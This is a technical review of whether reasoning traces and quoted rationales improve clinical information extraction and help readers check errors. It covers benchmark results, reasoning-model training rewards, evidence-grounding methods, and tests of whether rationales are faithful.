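The baseline may have hidden some benefit, since models often reason in writing even when told not to. Ariel and colleagues measured this effect on competition mathematics with Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, with its built-in reasoning off. Chain-of-thought prompting gained 2.7 points over the model's ordinary short-answer replies, but 16.0 points over replies that the researchers began for the model and cut off after a few words. However, unrequested reasoning in the baseline should only shrink a gain towards zero, so it can't easily explain why 82 models got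 worse.

### What went wrong in the traces

For GPT-4o and three open models, Wu and colleagues divided each task's notes into ten equal groups by trace length and compared the two prompts on the same notes within each group. The loss from step-by-step prompting grew with length, from roughly 5% to 15% for GPT-4o and from 5% to 22% for MeLLaMA-70B, a medical model. This doesn't prove that longer traces cause the loss. A model may write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong, in which case a shorter limit would not help.

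They also measured how closely each trace kept to the note. A program extracted the medical concepts in the note, $C_x$, and in the trace, $C_r$, and computed

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|C_r \cap C_x|}{|C_r \cup C_x|}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|C_r \cap C_x|}{|C_x|}$$

The example note has three concepts: chest pain, fever and aspirin. If a trace mentions chest pain, aspirin and a heart attack, the overlap is 2/4 and the coverage is 2/3. Step-by-step prompting did less harm when either number was high. This is again a correlation, but it suggests that models made errors partly by adding medical concepts that weren't in the note.

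The wording of the traces is consistent with this. Numbers, units and abbreviations such as "plt" (platelet count) were more common in traces that ended in a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues had first removed every word that also appeared in the note, so the model had introduced or rewritten these terms. This pattern is worrying for dose extraction.

Finally, they had OpenAI's o3 audit the traces of four models for three kinds of error:

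| Share of traces with | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B | MeLLaMA-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7.7% | 23.1% | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| Omission | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 87.8% |
| Incomplete reasoning | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 96.8% |

A hallucination here means a claim that neither the note nor medical knowledge supports. A clinical expert checked a random sample of 200 judgements and agreed with at least 97% of the errors that o3 flagged. That figure doesn't cover errors that o3 missed, so the true error rates could be higher.

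The audit covered one task predicting death and two diagnosing disease, all from hospital records, but no extraction task. Prediction and diagnosis leave room for speculation, while an extraction trace can mostly quote the note, so the rates may be lower for extraction. One mistake the expert noticed, treating conditions from the patient's history as current, would matter in extraction too.

### Models trained to reason

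DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes a trace under either prompt. Its loss of 2.1 points therefore comes from asking for a written analysis on top of the trace, and doesn't show what the trace itself contributes.

Alibaba's Qwen3 models allow a better test, because users can switch their trained reasoning ("thinking") on or off. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *BRIDGE*, the benchmark that supplied the 87 tasks, give separate scores for entity recognition and for event extraction, where the model must also find attributes such as severity and timing. These are F1 scores out of 100 with no worked examples:

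| Qwen3 model | Entities, thinking off | Entities, thinking on | Events, thinking off | Events, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235B | 36.6 | 42.5 | 21.3 | 24.9 |
| 32B | 36.2 | 40.8 | 23.0 | 24.8 |
| 30B | 30.6 | 39.3 | 20.3 | 26.1 |
| 14B | 31.3 | 39.4 | 20.2 | 22.8 |
| 8B | 26.1 | 38.6 | 15.5 | 23.9 |
| 4B | 26.1 | 35.6 | 19.2 | 23.0 |

Thinking helped at every size. It added more than 12 points on entities for the 8B model, but only about a point for the 1.7B and 0.6B models. But on judging how similar two texts are, thinking lowered the 235B model's score from 46.9 to 37.9.

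This is the most direct evidence that a trace can improve clinical extraction, and it seems to contradict the 95-model result. The overall scores for the same models show why both can be true:

| Qwen3 model | Thinking off | Off, step-by-step prompt | Thinking on | Off, five examples | On, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 46.6 | 46.8 |
| 8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 45.5 | 45.2 |
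| 4B | 33.3 | 33.2 | 38.5 | 42.8 | 42.7 |

With thinking off, the step-by-step prompt lowered the scores, while training to reason raised them by 3 to 6 points. Five randomly chosen examples raised them by about 10 points, and with those examples in the prompt, thinking made almost no difference. These are averages over all eight types of task, so thinking might still help extraction when the prompt has examples. But *BRIDGE* reports that five examples helped extraction in particular. The examples also improved 91 of the 95 models, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model, had the best overall score with five examples (55.5).

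Results on scientific papers are similar. *LA-RL* (You, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested three pairs of models, each with a reasoning and a non-reasoning version, on finding entities and the relations between them, such as which dataset a method was trained with. Without examples, DeepSeek-V3 scored 55.8 on entities and its reasoning counterpart R1 scored 71.2. Kimi-K2 scored 56.2 and its thinking version 63.1, while the two versions of Qwen3-Max were nearly equal (64.9 and 65.3). On relations, the three reasoning versions scored only 27 to 29. A conventional system trained on labelled papers did much better than any of the reasoning versions, scoring 86.9 on entities and 62.3 on relations.

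The newest models in a clinical comparison are in *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compared 18 open reasoning models with 6 open models without reasoning on 1,173 Chinese reports from three hospitals. The reasoning models did better on six of seven tasks. They found 43% of basic errors in the text, against 32% for the others, and 43% of misused terms, against 22%. They gave the right BI-RADS category, which rates how suspicious a breast finding is, for 44% of single-method reports, against 32%. The models without reasoning scored slightly higher on writing follow-up recommendations, though the difference could be chance.

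These gaps are hard to credit to reasoning because the two groups consist of different models. Open models from April 2026 averaged 0.59 in this benchmark, against 0.45 for those from before August 2025, and reasoning models are probably newer on average. Cheng and colleagues calculated their uncertainty by resampling reports, so their intervals don't account for one group having only six models. None of the seven tasks is extraction, either. Spotting an error in a report requires comparing its parts, which is harder than copying a phrase.

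There seems to be no test of the same 2026 model on clinical notes with reasoning on and off. Such a test is becoming harder to run because, according to Ariel and colleagues, the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off.

### Training a model to reason about entities

A developer with training data can go further and teach a model to reason about extraction itself. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning Paradigm for Named Entity Recognition*, built a system of this kind called ReasoningNER. They made it in five steps:

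1. DeepSeek-R1 read sentences from Pile-NER, a general collection of labelled text. For each sentence it wrote a reasoning trace and a new list of entities.
2. A check threw out any sample whose trace didn't justify every entity, or whose list broke the required format.
3. A second model, Qwen3 32B, scored each remaining trace from 0 to 10 for logic and accuracy. Huang and colleagues set the threshold at 9, which left 45,787 samples.
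4. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model to write the trace and then the entities. The loss is the usual one for a generative model, except that the text to reproduce now includes the trace as well as the answer.
5. They improved the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of showing the model correct ones, on 4,703 sentences from 20 labelled datasets.

In the last step, the model writes a group of $G$ different outputs for the same sentence. Each output $o_i$ receives the reward

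$$R(o_i) = 10\,R_{F1}(o_i) + R_{schema}(o_i)$$

$R_{F1}$ is the F1 of the extracted entities, from 0 to 1. $R_{schema}$ is 1 if the output has the right format and uses only permitted entity types, and 0 otherwise. Training then compares each output with the group average:

$$A_i = R(o_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R(o_j)$$

Suppose a model produces three outputs for the four items in the example note. The first is perfect and gets a reward of 11. The second has an F1 of 0.75 in a valid format and gets 8.5. The third has the same F1 but uses a forbidden type, so it gets 7.5. The average reward is 9, so the outputs' advantages are +2, −0.5 and −1.5. Training makes the first output more likely and the other two less likely. It also limits the size of each change and penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point.

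The reward does not depend on the trace, so a trace with bad reasons receives the full reward if the right entities follow it. This training therefore does not ensure that the trace is faithful.

Huang and colleagues measured what each ingredient adds to a 1.7-billion-parameter model, averaged over seven datasets on subjects such as politics, music and restaurants:

| Training | F1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
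| None | 31.9 | |
| Original Pile-NER labels | 40.3 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1's labels, without traces | 60.6 | 20.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1's labels, with traces | 63.0 | 2.4 |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 65.1 | 2.1 |

In Huang and colleagues' results, relabelling the data added about 20 points and the traces added 2.4. This suggests that ReasoningNER works mainly because its labels are better, although they present it as a shift from pattern matching to reasoning. Reasoning may have helped indirectly, since R1 reasoned before it labelled and the filters removed samples with weak traces. We also can't tell from the table whether reinforcement learning would have added the same 2.1 points to a model that writes no traces.

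The larger 8B version averaged 72.4 on the same datasets. The main comparison is with GPT-4, a 2023 model that scored 60.1 without training on the task. The ordinary Qwen3 8B reasoning model is a stronger baseline, scoring 65.4, also without training on the task.

With few labels the results look strong, although the text is news. Huang and colleagues continued training the 8B model on 1% of the CoNLL03 training set, about 140 sentences, and it reached an F1 of 87.1, compared with 82.8 for UIE and 79.2 for KnowCoder, two earlier generative systems. With 10% of the labels, ReasoningNER reached 92.9. But UIE and KnowCoder are different models, and there is no version of ReasoningNER without traces, so its lead may again come from better pretraining. The 20 datasets used in reinforcement learning also appear to include CoNLL03. If so, the model had already seen some CoNLL03 labels before the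 1% test.

The evidence closest to medicine comes from six collections of biomedical research text. "Untrained" means that the model had not trained on any of these collections, and each rival score is the best among the systems that Huang and colleagues compared:

| Collection | What it marks | ReasoningNER, untrained | Best rival, untrained | ReasoningNER, trained | Best rival, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
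| AnatEM | Anatomy | 49.5 | 33.3 | 89.9 | 89.2 |
| BC2GM | Genes | 43.3 | 47.9 | 84.5 | 83.7 |
| BC4CHEMD | Chemicals | 53.1 | 47.9 | 91.6 | 89.2 |
| BC5CDR | Chemicals and diseases | 74.8 | 68.0 | 90.1 | 89.3 |
| GENIA | Molecular biology | 58.9 | 55.5 | 78.3 | 78.9 |
| NCBI | Diseases | 69.9 | 61.9 | 87.9 | 87.8 |

Without local labels, ReasoningNER leads on five of the six collections, by 3 to 16 points. With full training, the leads mostly shrink to a point or less. The Qwen3 models with five examples followed the same pattern. Research papers are also tidier than clinical notes, so we can't tell from either half of the table how well the system would do on a hospital's records.

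### Diagnosing an error before fixing it

You et al. noticed that a model reflecting in free form can detect that something is wrong without identifying the mistake. In their system, LA-RL, a 7-billion-parameter model writes a first extraction, picks error labels from a fixed list (such as "missing entities" or "wrong entity boundary"), and then revises its answer.

To create training data, the group collected the mistakes of an untrained model and had DeepSeek-V3 label them against the correct answers. After fine-tuning on these, they used reinforcement learning in two stages. The reward in the first stage depends only on the final answer:

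$$r_{I} = r_{ner} + 2\,r_{re} + 0.5\,r_{fmt}$$

Here $r_{ner}$ and $r_{re}$ are the F1 scores for entities and relations, and $r_{fmt}$ rewards a valid format. The second stage adds the relation F1 of the first attempt, $r_{II} = r_{I} + r_{re}^{(1)}$, so the model is also rewarded for extracting relations correctly before it reflects.

The tests used papers from the same collection as the training data and papers from outside it:

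| Version | Relations, same collection | Relations, outside | Entities, same collection | Entities, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 59.6 | 36.8 | 83.0 | 65.4 |
| Free-form reflection | 62.7 | 56.2 | 83.7 | 75.3 |
| Error labels only | 64.3 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 76.2 |
| Full LA-RL | 66.3 | 56.7 | 86.9 | 75.3 |

On outside papers, the full system beat fine-tuning by about 20 points on relations, but plain free-form reflection did almost as well. The error labels clearly helped only on papers like those in the training set. All three reflecting versions also went through both stages of reinforcement learning, and the fine-tuned version did not, so part of the 20-point gain may come from that training rather than from reflection.

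Results on Chinese event extraction support that suspicion. For finding the participants and details of an event, fine-tuning alone scored 32.1. A first training stage that rewarded the revised answer raised this to 35.6, and a second that also rewarded the first attempt raised it to 49.6. The second stage also added training, so the changed reward may not explain the whole gain, but much of the benefit still seems to come from a better first attempt rather than a better correction.

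### Why the results differ

An obvious explanation is that extraction tasks need different amounts of reasoning. To extract "81 mg", a model only has to copy it. To turn "two days ago" into a calendar date, it has to find the date of the note and subtract. If a note lists insulin and metformin but never states that the patient has diabetes, the model has to infer the diagnosis.

Reasoning helps most when there is something to calculate. *WearableQA* (2026) contains questions about readings from wearable health devices. On questions about a single signal, chain-of-thought prompting raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by up to 27 points, while open models gained about 2 points on average. Clinical letters can require similar work. In *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction* (2026), a system must work out how often a patient has seizures from statements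 scattered through a letter. GPT-5 wrote the artificial letters and traces showing how to find the relevant phrases, interpret the times and compute the frequency. Smaller models then trained on these traces. Ordinary code can also do such arithmetic, as in Laufer and colleagues' pipeline.

Records with several linked parts should benefit too, since the model has to decide which dose goes with which drug. *Relation Extraction Capabilities of LLMs on Clinical Text* (2026), which covers English and Turkish, gives this modest support. A fixed reasoning template without examples barely improved on the basic prompt. The best chain-of-thought prompt built the reasoning into the structure of the output, which gave the model less freedom to digress. But an older Google model, Flash 1.5, did better with five retrieved examples than with any reasoning prompt.

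The need for reasoning can't fully explain the gains, because thinking helped the Qwen3 models at least as much on entities as on events, even though entities should be simpler. A trace probably also works as a rough draft, where the model can list candidates, compare each one with the definitions in the prompt and notice what it missed before answering. Small models often extract too little. In the clinical benchmark that accompanies *Domain-specific versus general large language models*, the Llama models failed mainly by missing entities, particularly short mentions and repeated items such as vital signs. Labelled examples teach a model what to include more directly, which would explain why traces add so little once it has them. A trained model can easily handle "no fever", but it is more likely to misread a long list after "denies", and a trace probably helps by letting it check each item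 in turn.

A reasoning trace can also lower accuracy when the reasoning is sound, because the model may not give its answer in the required format. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026) reports that chain-of-thought prompting lowered the accuracy of seven of nine models by 9 to 37 points on a multiple-choice legal task. The proposed cause is that the models stopped following the answer format as they wrote. On another legal task, one model gained 44 points with chain-of-thought prompting because the scoring program had been unable to read its direct answers. A similar failure could affect extraction and be harder to notice. If the trace paraphrases "two days ago" as "48 hours before arrival" and the model copies the paraphrase into its answer, exact matching counts a correct reading as wrong.

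### What a trace costs

A trace makes the output longer, and generation time grows in proportion. The answer for the example note might take 60 tokens. In *Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies for Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, a study of medical benchmarks, even models not trained to reason used about 500 to 1,000 tokens when allowed to reason, and raising the token limit didn't make them write more. At that rate, a million notes need 500 million to a billion extra tokens, which would take a server generating 1,000 tokens a second 6 to 12 days. Models trained to reason often write far more.

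Some methods need even more computation. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) describes self-consistency, in which the model writes several traces for the same report and a vote decides the answer. Five traces take five times as much computation as one. Longer answers also keep people waiting longer. In *Locally-deployed vs. cloud-based AI in healthcare*, which tested models on medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 was the most accurate but took much longer to respond. The 8-billion-parameter version, which a hospital could run itself, followed the required format less reliably and so left more answers for people to check.

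Huang and colleagues name slower output as the main limitation of ReasoningNER and suggest mixing answers with and without traces. In their ablation, the model that trained on DeepSeek-R1's labels and wrote no traces scored 60.6, only 2.4 points below the version that reasoned before every answer. A hospital could therefore have a reasoning model label a few thousand of its own notes once, then distil those labels into a small model that writes only the answers. It could still use traces for the few fields that need inference, such as an unstated diagnosis.

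## Can a reader use the rationale to check an extraction?

A reasoning trace that adds little accuracy could still be worth generating if it helps someone catch the remaining errors. That person is usually a clinician or a data abstractor, who fills in research forms from medical records. A usable explanation of an extraction lets them find the evidence in the note, see why the system left a candidate out, and notice a mistake, in less time than reading the note would take. The three-sentence example note is short enough to check without an explanation, but the notes that Mukherjee and colleagues collected had a median length of 1,043 words at one hospital and 1,553 at the other. At 250 words a minute, they take about four to six minutes to read per patient.

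### Four kinds of account

For the example note, a model could back up its entries in these ways:

| Form | Example | What a program can check | What a person has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | "The patient takes aspirin for chest pain, so it is a current drug." | Almost nothing | Every claim |
| Quotation | "Started aspirin 81 mg daily" | Whether the note contains these words | Whether they support the entry |
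| Position | Sentence 3 | Whether the note has a sentence 3 | Whether that sentence supports the entry |
| Quotation with a reason | "No fever": the word "No" rules the symptom out | Whether the note contains the quoted words | Whether the reason follows from them |

The note never gives a reason for the aspirin, but a reader has to go back to the note to notice this, and the rationale was supposed to make that unnecessary.

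A quotation is enough to check a dose, but some entries also need a reason. In the NIH study, the models had to infer some conditions from drugs or laboratory results. If a form has "diabetes: yes" next to the quotation "metformin 500 mg", a clinician can guess the link, but a research assistant might not. A short reason shows the inference and lets a reader question it, since doctors sometimes prescribe metformin for other conditions.

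### Checking that a quotation is real

A program can check a quotation by searching for it in the note, but the developer has to decide how exact the match must be. *Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines*, a genomics project, uses two tests. The strict one ignores capital letters and differences in spacing. The looser one also deletes every character that isn't a letter or a digit. A quotation that passes only the looser test differs from the source in punctuation, such as the type of hyphen, while one that fails both is a paraphrase or an invention. The looser test is risky for doses in clinical notes because it deletes decimal points.

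Mukherjee and colleagues also used string matching to check whether the excerpts their 46 models quoted were in the notes, and reported the results in the article's supplement. The F1 scores in the article count only the yes-or-no answers, so a model got full credit for a right answer even if the quotation was invented.

Earlier, Gero and colleagues compared the quotations from their self-verification method with human annotations. On abstracts of clinical trials, 93% of GPT-4's quotations and 84% of GPT-3.5's overlapped with words that people had marked as naming a treatment. People had marked less than 3.7% of the text, so chance can't explain the agreement. But the test didn't require a quotation to match the item it was meant to support, so a quotation about the placebo would apparently have counted as correct even if the model had offered it as evidence for the drug. Gero and colleagues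 expect short quotations to make auditing efficient, but they didn't measure how long auditing takes.

Long records make quoting much harder. *EVIGEN* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that predicts outcomes such as a later diagnosis of ADHD from years of a patient's records. Its method of checking would also suit extraction. For each prediction, a language model writes a rationale with five factors, each with a quotation, the ID of the source note and a brief reason. In one example, the quotation describes a toddler as an "ex-32 weeker", and the reason given is that very premature birth raises the risk of ADHD. A program checks the ID and the quotation. GPT-4o then reads the rationale without the record and judges whether each reason follows from its quotation.

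Li and colleagues gave the language models either the whole record, passages from an ordinary search, or passages that a small trained network had picked as most predictive (the EviGen method). The ADHD records averaged about 108,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of rationales in which every quotation and ID was correct:

| Model | Whole record | Ordinary search | EviGen |
|---|---|---|---|
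| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 35.3 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.3 | 78.3 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.3 | 47.5 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.9 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

This score is strict because one bad quotation out of five fails the whole rationale. If the errors were independent, GPT-4o-mini's score of 73.1% would mean about 94% of its individual factors passed, and its score of 8.9% would mean about 62% did. Most of the improvement came from giving the models less text, and for GPT-4o-mini an ordinary search did as well as EviGen.

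Qwen3 32B, the only reasoning model of the four, quoted less accurately than the others when working from EviGen's passages. But when its quotations were correct, its reasons almost always followed from them. A result from one model doesn't establish that reasoning harms copying in general, though a developer who wants exact quotations should test whether it does.

Larger models from 2026 can usually copy accurately, at least from tidy text. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 questions about four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and required a quotation for every claim. Apart from small differences in formatting, all of Claude Opus 5's and Gemini 3.8 Flash's quotations matched the guidelines, compared with 69% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 66% of GPT-4.1 mini's. Clinical notes are probably harder to quote than guidelines because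 they are full of abbreviations.

### Pointing to the evidence

A model can give the location of its evidence instead of copying it. Models are bad at counting characters, but they can read line numbers that software has added to the text. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions about hospital guidelines. The model outputs only line numbers, and ordinary code looks up those lines and shows them to the reader, so the answer can't contain invented text.

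On 96 questions about short guidelines from a London hospital, the open model gpt-oss-120b recovered 94% of the words in the reference answers when it chose lines and 83% when it copied sentences. But the line-based answers were longer, averaging 109 words against 45 for the copied ones. Only 54% of the words in the line-based answers matched the reference answers, compared with 79% for the copied ones. The experts had built the reference answers by selecting lines, which may have favoured the line method a little.

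Three clinicians, all members of the research team, rated the line-based answers. They considered 62.5% of them just right and found no major omissions, although about 29% contained unnecessary material. Answers from a prompt that asked for the smallest safe set of sentences were shorter, but the clinicians found a major omission in 16.7% of them. On national guidelines of about 5,000 words, GPT-5 mini's line-based answers averaged 441 words, compared with 28 for the reference answers, so a reader would still have to search them for the evidence.

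Wrong line numbers, however, are harder to detect than misquotations. If a model misquotes a note, the search fails and the program can warn the reader, but a wrong line number still points to a real line. Some hospital databases also store notes without line breaks, so the software would have to split the text into sentences before numbering them.

Wrong pointers are common in harder tasks. The MEDIQA-OE competition asked systems to extract doctors' orders, such as drugs and laboratory tests, from conversations with patients (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction*). A system had to give each order's type, description and reason, and the numbers of the conversation turns that support it (Karim and Uzuner, 2025, *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-OE 2025*). The conversations average about 100 turns, and the supporting evidence usually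 takes up one or two.

The winning system had an F1 of 81.5 (out of 100) for the type of order but only 63.0 for the supporting turns. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, since there are only four types to choose from. Karim and Uzuner's own system, a Llama 4 model with no training on the task, scored 30.3 on supporting turns with no example in the prompt and 41.3 with one. The other three scores rose by only 2 to 4 points, so the example seems to have especially helped the model recognize what counts as evidence. Their program discarded turn numbers that didn't exist in the conversation, but it couldn't catch a number that pointed to the wrong turn.

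### A real quotation for a wrong value

Suppose the example note says "No fever", but a model lists fever as present and quotes only the word "fever". The quoted word is in the note, but the entry is wrong, and a reader would have seen the error at once if the model had quoted "No fever". Software can supply the missing context without relying on the model, by finding the quoted words in the note and displaying the whole sentence around them.

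It is harder to deal with a quotation that supports only part of an entry. Zhang and colleagues had a judge model decide whether each quotation supported every point of its claim. Two people who labelled 70 of the same cases agreed well with the judge (kappa of 0.86 and 0.81). For claims that had only partial support, another prompt searched the guideline sections that the model had read for the missing evidence. The table gives results for six of the 14 models, as percentages of all the claims each model made:

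| Model | Has a real quotation | Quotation supports the whole claim | Support exists in the quotation or the text the model read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

For most of these models, almost all quotations would pass a string-matching check, but the quotations often leave out part of the evidence. In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant woman should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to prevent preeclampsia. The quotation supported the dose and the purpose but didn't mention the 12 weeks. A reader who sees that the dose matches may accept the starting date without checking it.

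The same thing could happen with the example note. A model might output "aspirin; dose: 81 mg; started: two days ago" with the quotation "Started aspirin 81 mg daily". The quotation supports the dose, but "two days" refers to the chest pain. Asking for a separate quotation for each field would expose the error, because no sentence gives a date for the aspirin.

Extracted fields are shorter than sentences of medical advice, so partial support is probably less common in extraction. Zhang and colleagues found that longer claims had less complete support, although length explained only part of the difference between models. Most models improved when the prompt required quotations to cover every point. Even a fully supported claim can be wrong, because the source can be out of date or mistaken.

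### Missing items have no quotation

If a system leaves chest pain out of its list, the reader has no entry to click on. This matters because most answers on a typical form are negative. In the NIH notes, the average patient had about 4 of the 29 conditions, so about 25 of the correct answers were "no". Some notes contain a sentence such as "no history of diabetes", but for many conditions a reader can confirm the absence only by reading the whole note.

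The NIH scores can be used to estimate how much checking quotations could help at best. Llama 3.3 70B, which had the highest F1, found 75.6% of the conditions, and 69.7% of its positive answers were right. If a reader checked the quotation behind every "yes" and deleted every wrong answer, precision would rise to 100%, but recall would stay at 75.6%, so F1 would rise from 0.725 to 0.86. About 400 of the 1,666 conditions in the answer key would still be missing.

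Gero and colleagues suggest showing readers the items the model removed, such as the liver fibrosis in their illustration, each with its quotation. This would explain why the model left out an item, but only if the model had considered it.

A form could also require a quotation for every "no" and use "not documented" for everything else. Murin found that models are inconsistent about this distinction. A program could then enforce part of it by rejecting any "no" without a quotation, but this wouldn't help with a condition that the note mentions and the model overlooked.

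### What clinicians ask for

For *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026) spent eight months designing an extraction tool, Libretto, with nine researchers from seven cancer research teams. From the earliest mock-ups, the teams wanted the tool to highlight the phrase behind each extraction. In the finished version, clicking on an entry opens the source note at the right place. A liver cancer specialist said that this "makes it easy to verify". The researchers helped design the tool and could become co-authors of the paper, so they may have judged it more favourably than outsiders would.

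The group saw no hallucinations using GPT-5 mini, but the teams ran into obstacles in 12 of their 14 extraction tasks, and links to the source solved few of them. One pathology report produced two conflicting extractions, and the researcher trusted the one from the diagnostics section. Another team takes the date of diagnosis only from the surgical specimen, because doctors' notes are sometimes wrong. A quotation from either source would look equally convincing, so several researchers asked the tool to rank its results by the reliability of the note.

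Another problem was that one prompt produced more than 300 extractions for a single patient, most of them redundant. Checking that many links is unlikely to be faster than reading the notes. Libretto split long notes into pieces and sometimes reported a negative finding because a piece contained nothing relevant. The fix was to instruct the model to output nothing for such pieces.

Notes don't state some facts directly. Performance status, a measure of how well a patient functions physically, is often missing, and the liver cancer specialist teaches students to infer it from clues such as a walking aid or a stay in a nursing home. To check such an inference, a reader needs both the clue and the reasoning, so a quotation with a reason would be more useful than a quotation alone.

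The teams also needed to know whether a prompt was good enough to run on everyone. The liver cancer specialist described checking five patients at a time, adjusting the prompt, and running it on 100 once the results looked right. But five patients without an error are weak evidence, because the share of all patients with an error could still be as high as about 45% (95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 error-free patients, none of whom were used to improve the prompt.

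### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Stated preferences don't show whether people find more errors. The controlled studies come from general question answering, and their results for explanations are discouraging. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered factual questions with a language model's help. They relied more on both right and wrong answers when the model explained them. Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on right ones, though by less than explanations did.

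*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested reasoning traces, summaries of traces, and explanations written after the answer on participants who could not verify the answers themselves. The traces and the explanations written after the answer made participants more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes the same pattern in earlier research.

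The results of the two experiments are consistent if readers need something independent to check the answer against. An explanation comes from the same model as the answer and can fluently repeat its mistakes, while a source lets the reader compare the answer with text the model didn't write. A clinician with the note open is in a better position than the participants in the false-trust study, but only if they read it.

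A trace that contradicts itself may still help a reader spot an error. In the 2025 reliance study, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent. A reader might also catch the cases that Luo and colleagues saw, where a wrong answer came after correct reasoning. But a reader would have no such inconsistency to notice in a trace that is wrong from beginning to end.

The clinical evidence on readers is much thinner. Li and colleagues asked seven medical students to rate EviGen's rationales, which averaged 3.49 out of 5, against 3.34 for an ordinary explanation. Six of the seven preferred EviGen. But the students had no access to the records, so they had to assume that the predictions were correct and the quotations real. Their ratings measure how plausible the rationales were, not whether they help a reader catch mistakes. Li and colleagues warn that reviewers may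 trust a fluent, well-cited rationale too much when it is wrong.

There seems to be no controlled study of clinicians or abstractors checking extractions with and without rationales, though one would be simple to design. Researchers could insert known errors into a set of extractions, give abstractors the entries alone, with quotations or with reasoning traces, and measure how many errors they catch and how much time they take. The errors should include missing items as well as wrong values, since quotations will probably help much less with the missing items.

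### When the source is enough

For a simple lookup, a reader may only need a source to check the entry against. If the entry is "aspirin 81 mg daily" and the highlighted sentence is "Started aspirin 81 mg daily", the entry is right, even if the model guessed aspirin because patients with chest pain often take it. A rationale can therefore serve this purpose without being faithful, as long as it is grounded.

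In EviGen, a separate network makes the prediction, and the language model receives the finished probability and then writes the reasons. The scores for how much each passage contributed come from the predicting network, but the written reasons don't. A clinician can check every quotation and still not know whether those reasons had anything to do with the prediction. Li and colleagues say their checks measure faithfulness, but by the definition used here, they measure whether the rationale is grounded and consistent.

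This is a more serious problem when nobody will check most of the outputs. Suppose a model marks aspirin as a current drug whenever the note mentions chest pain. An abstractor who checks 20 notes in which the patients really do take aspirin will find a good supporting quotation every time. But in the thousands of notes that nobody reads, the model will also mark aspirin as current for patients with chest pain who have stopped taking it. A faithful account of the reasoning could expose the bad rule in the first 20 notes.

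## How can one test whether a rationale is faithful to the model?

An abstractor can check a quotation against the note, but nobody can tell from reading a rationale whether it describes what led the model to its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing a plausible rationale, which convinces people, with a faithful one. They argue that human ratings measure only plausibility, since a person who already understood the model wouldn't need the rationale. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing the prompt, the trace or the note and checking whether the answer responds as the rationale implies.

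### A full definition

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against inferring faithfulness from usefulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because highlighted punctuation would alert them to errors, but the highlights would not reflect how the model works. So a trial in which rationales helped abstractors catch errors wouldn't show that the rationales were faithful.

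Every explanation simplifies the model, so it is always possible to find an input for which the explanation fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs, instead of classifying it as faithful or unfaithful.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, divide faithfulness into four criteria. For example, a model might list aspirin as a current drug and write the trace "The patient started aspirin, so it is a current drug."

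| Criterion | Requirement | How the aspirin trace could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Changing a step can change the answer | With "started" changed to "stopped" in the trace, the model still lists aspirin as current |
| Causal dependence | The answer results from the reasoning | The model copies "current" from a worked example in the prompt |
| Completeness | The trace gives every critical cause | The model also relied on the chest pain, which the trace leaves out |
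| Soundness | The steps meet normal standards of reasoning | The trace infers current use from an aspirin allergy |

Completeness covers only the critical causes, so a trace doesn't have to describe every computation in the network. Barez and colleagues call the four criteria jointly necessary, but they also write that soundness isn't strictly required, because a model can reason badly. The second position makes more sense. If a model treats an allergy as a prescription, a trace that shows this is faithful, and a hospital would want to see it.

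### Why the written reasons may not be the cause

When a model has written a trace $r$ and is about to write its answer $a$, it computes

$$p(a \mid X, P, r)$$

where $X$ is the note and $P$ is the prompt. The trace is one of three inputs. The model can still read the note and the prompt, and nothing in the formula makes it give the trace any weight. Training doesn't ensure this either. Next-word prediction rewards text that resembles what people write, and people usually write reasons that fit their conclusions. Reinforcement learning often rewards only the final answer, as in the training of ReasoningNER.

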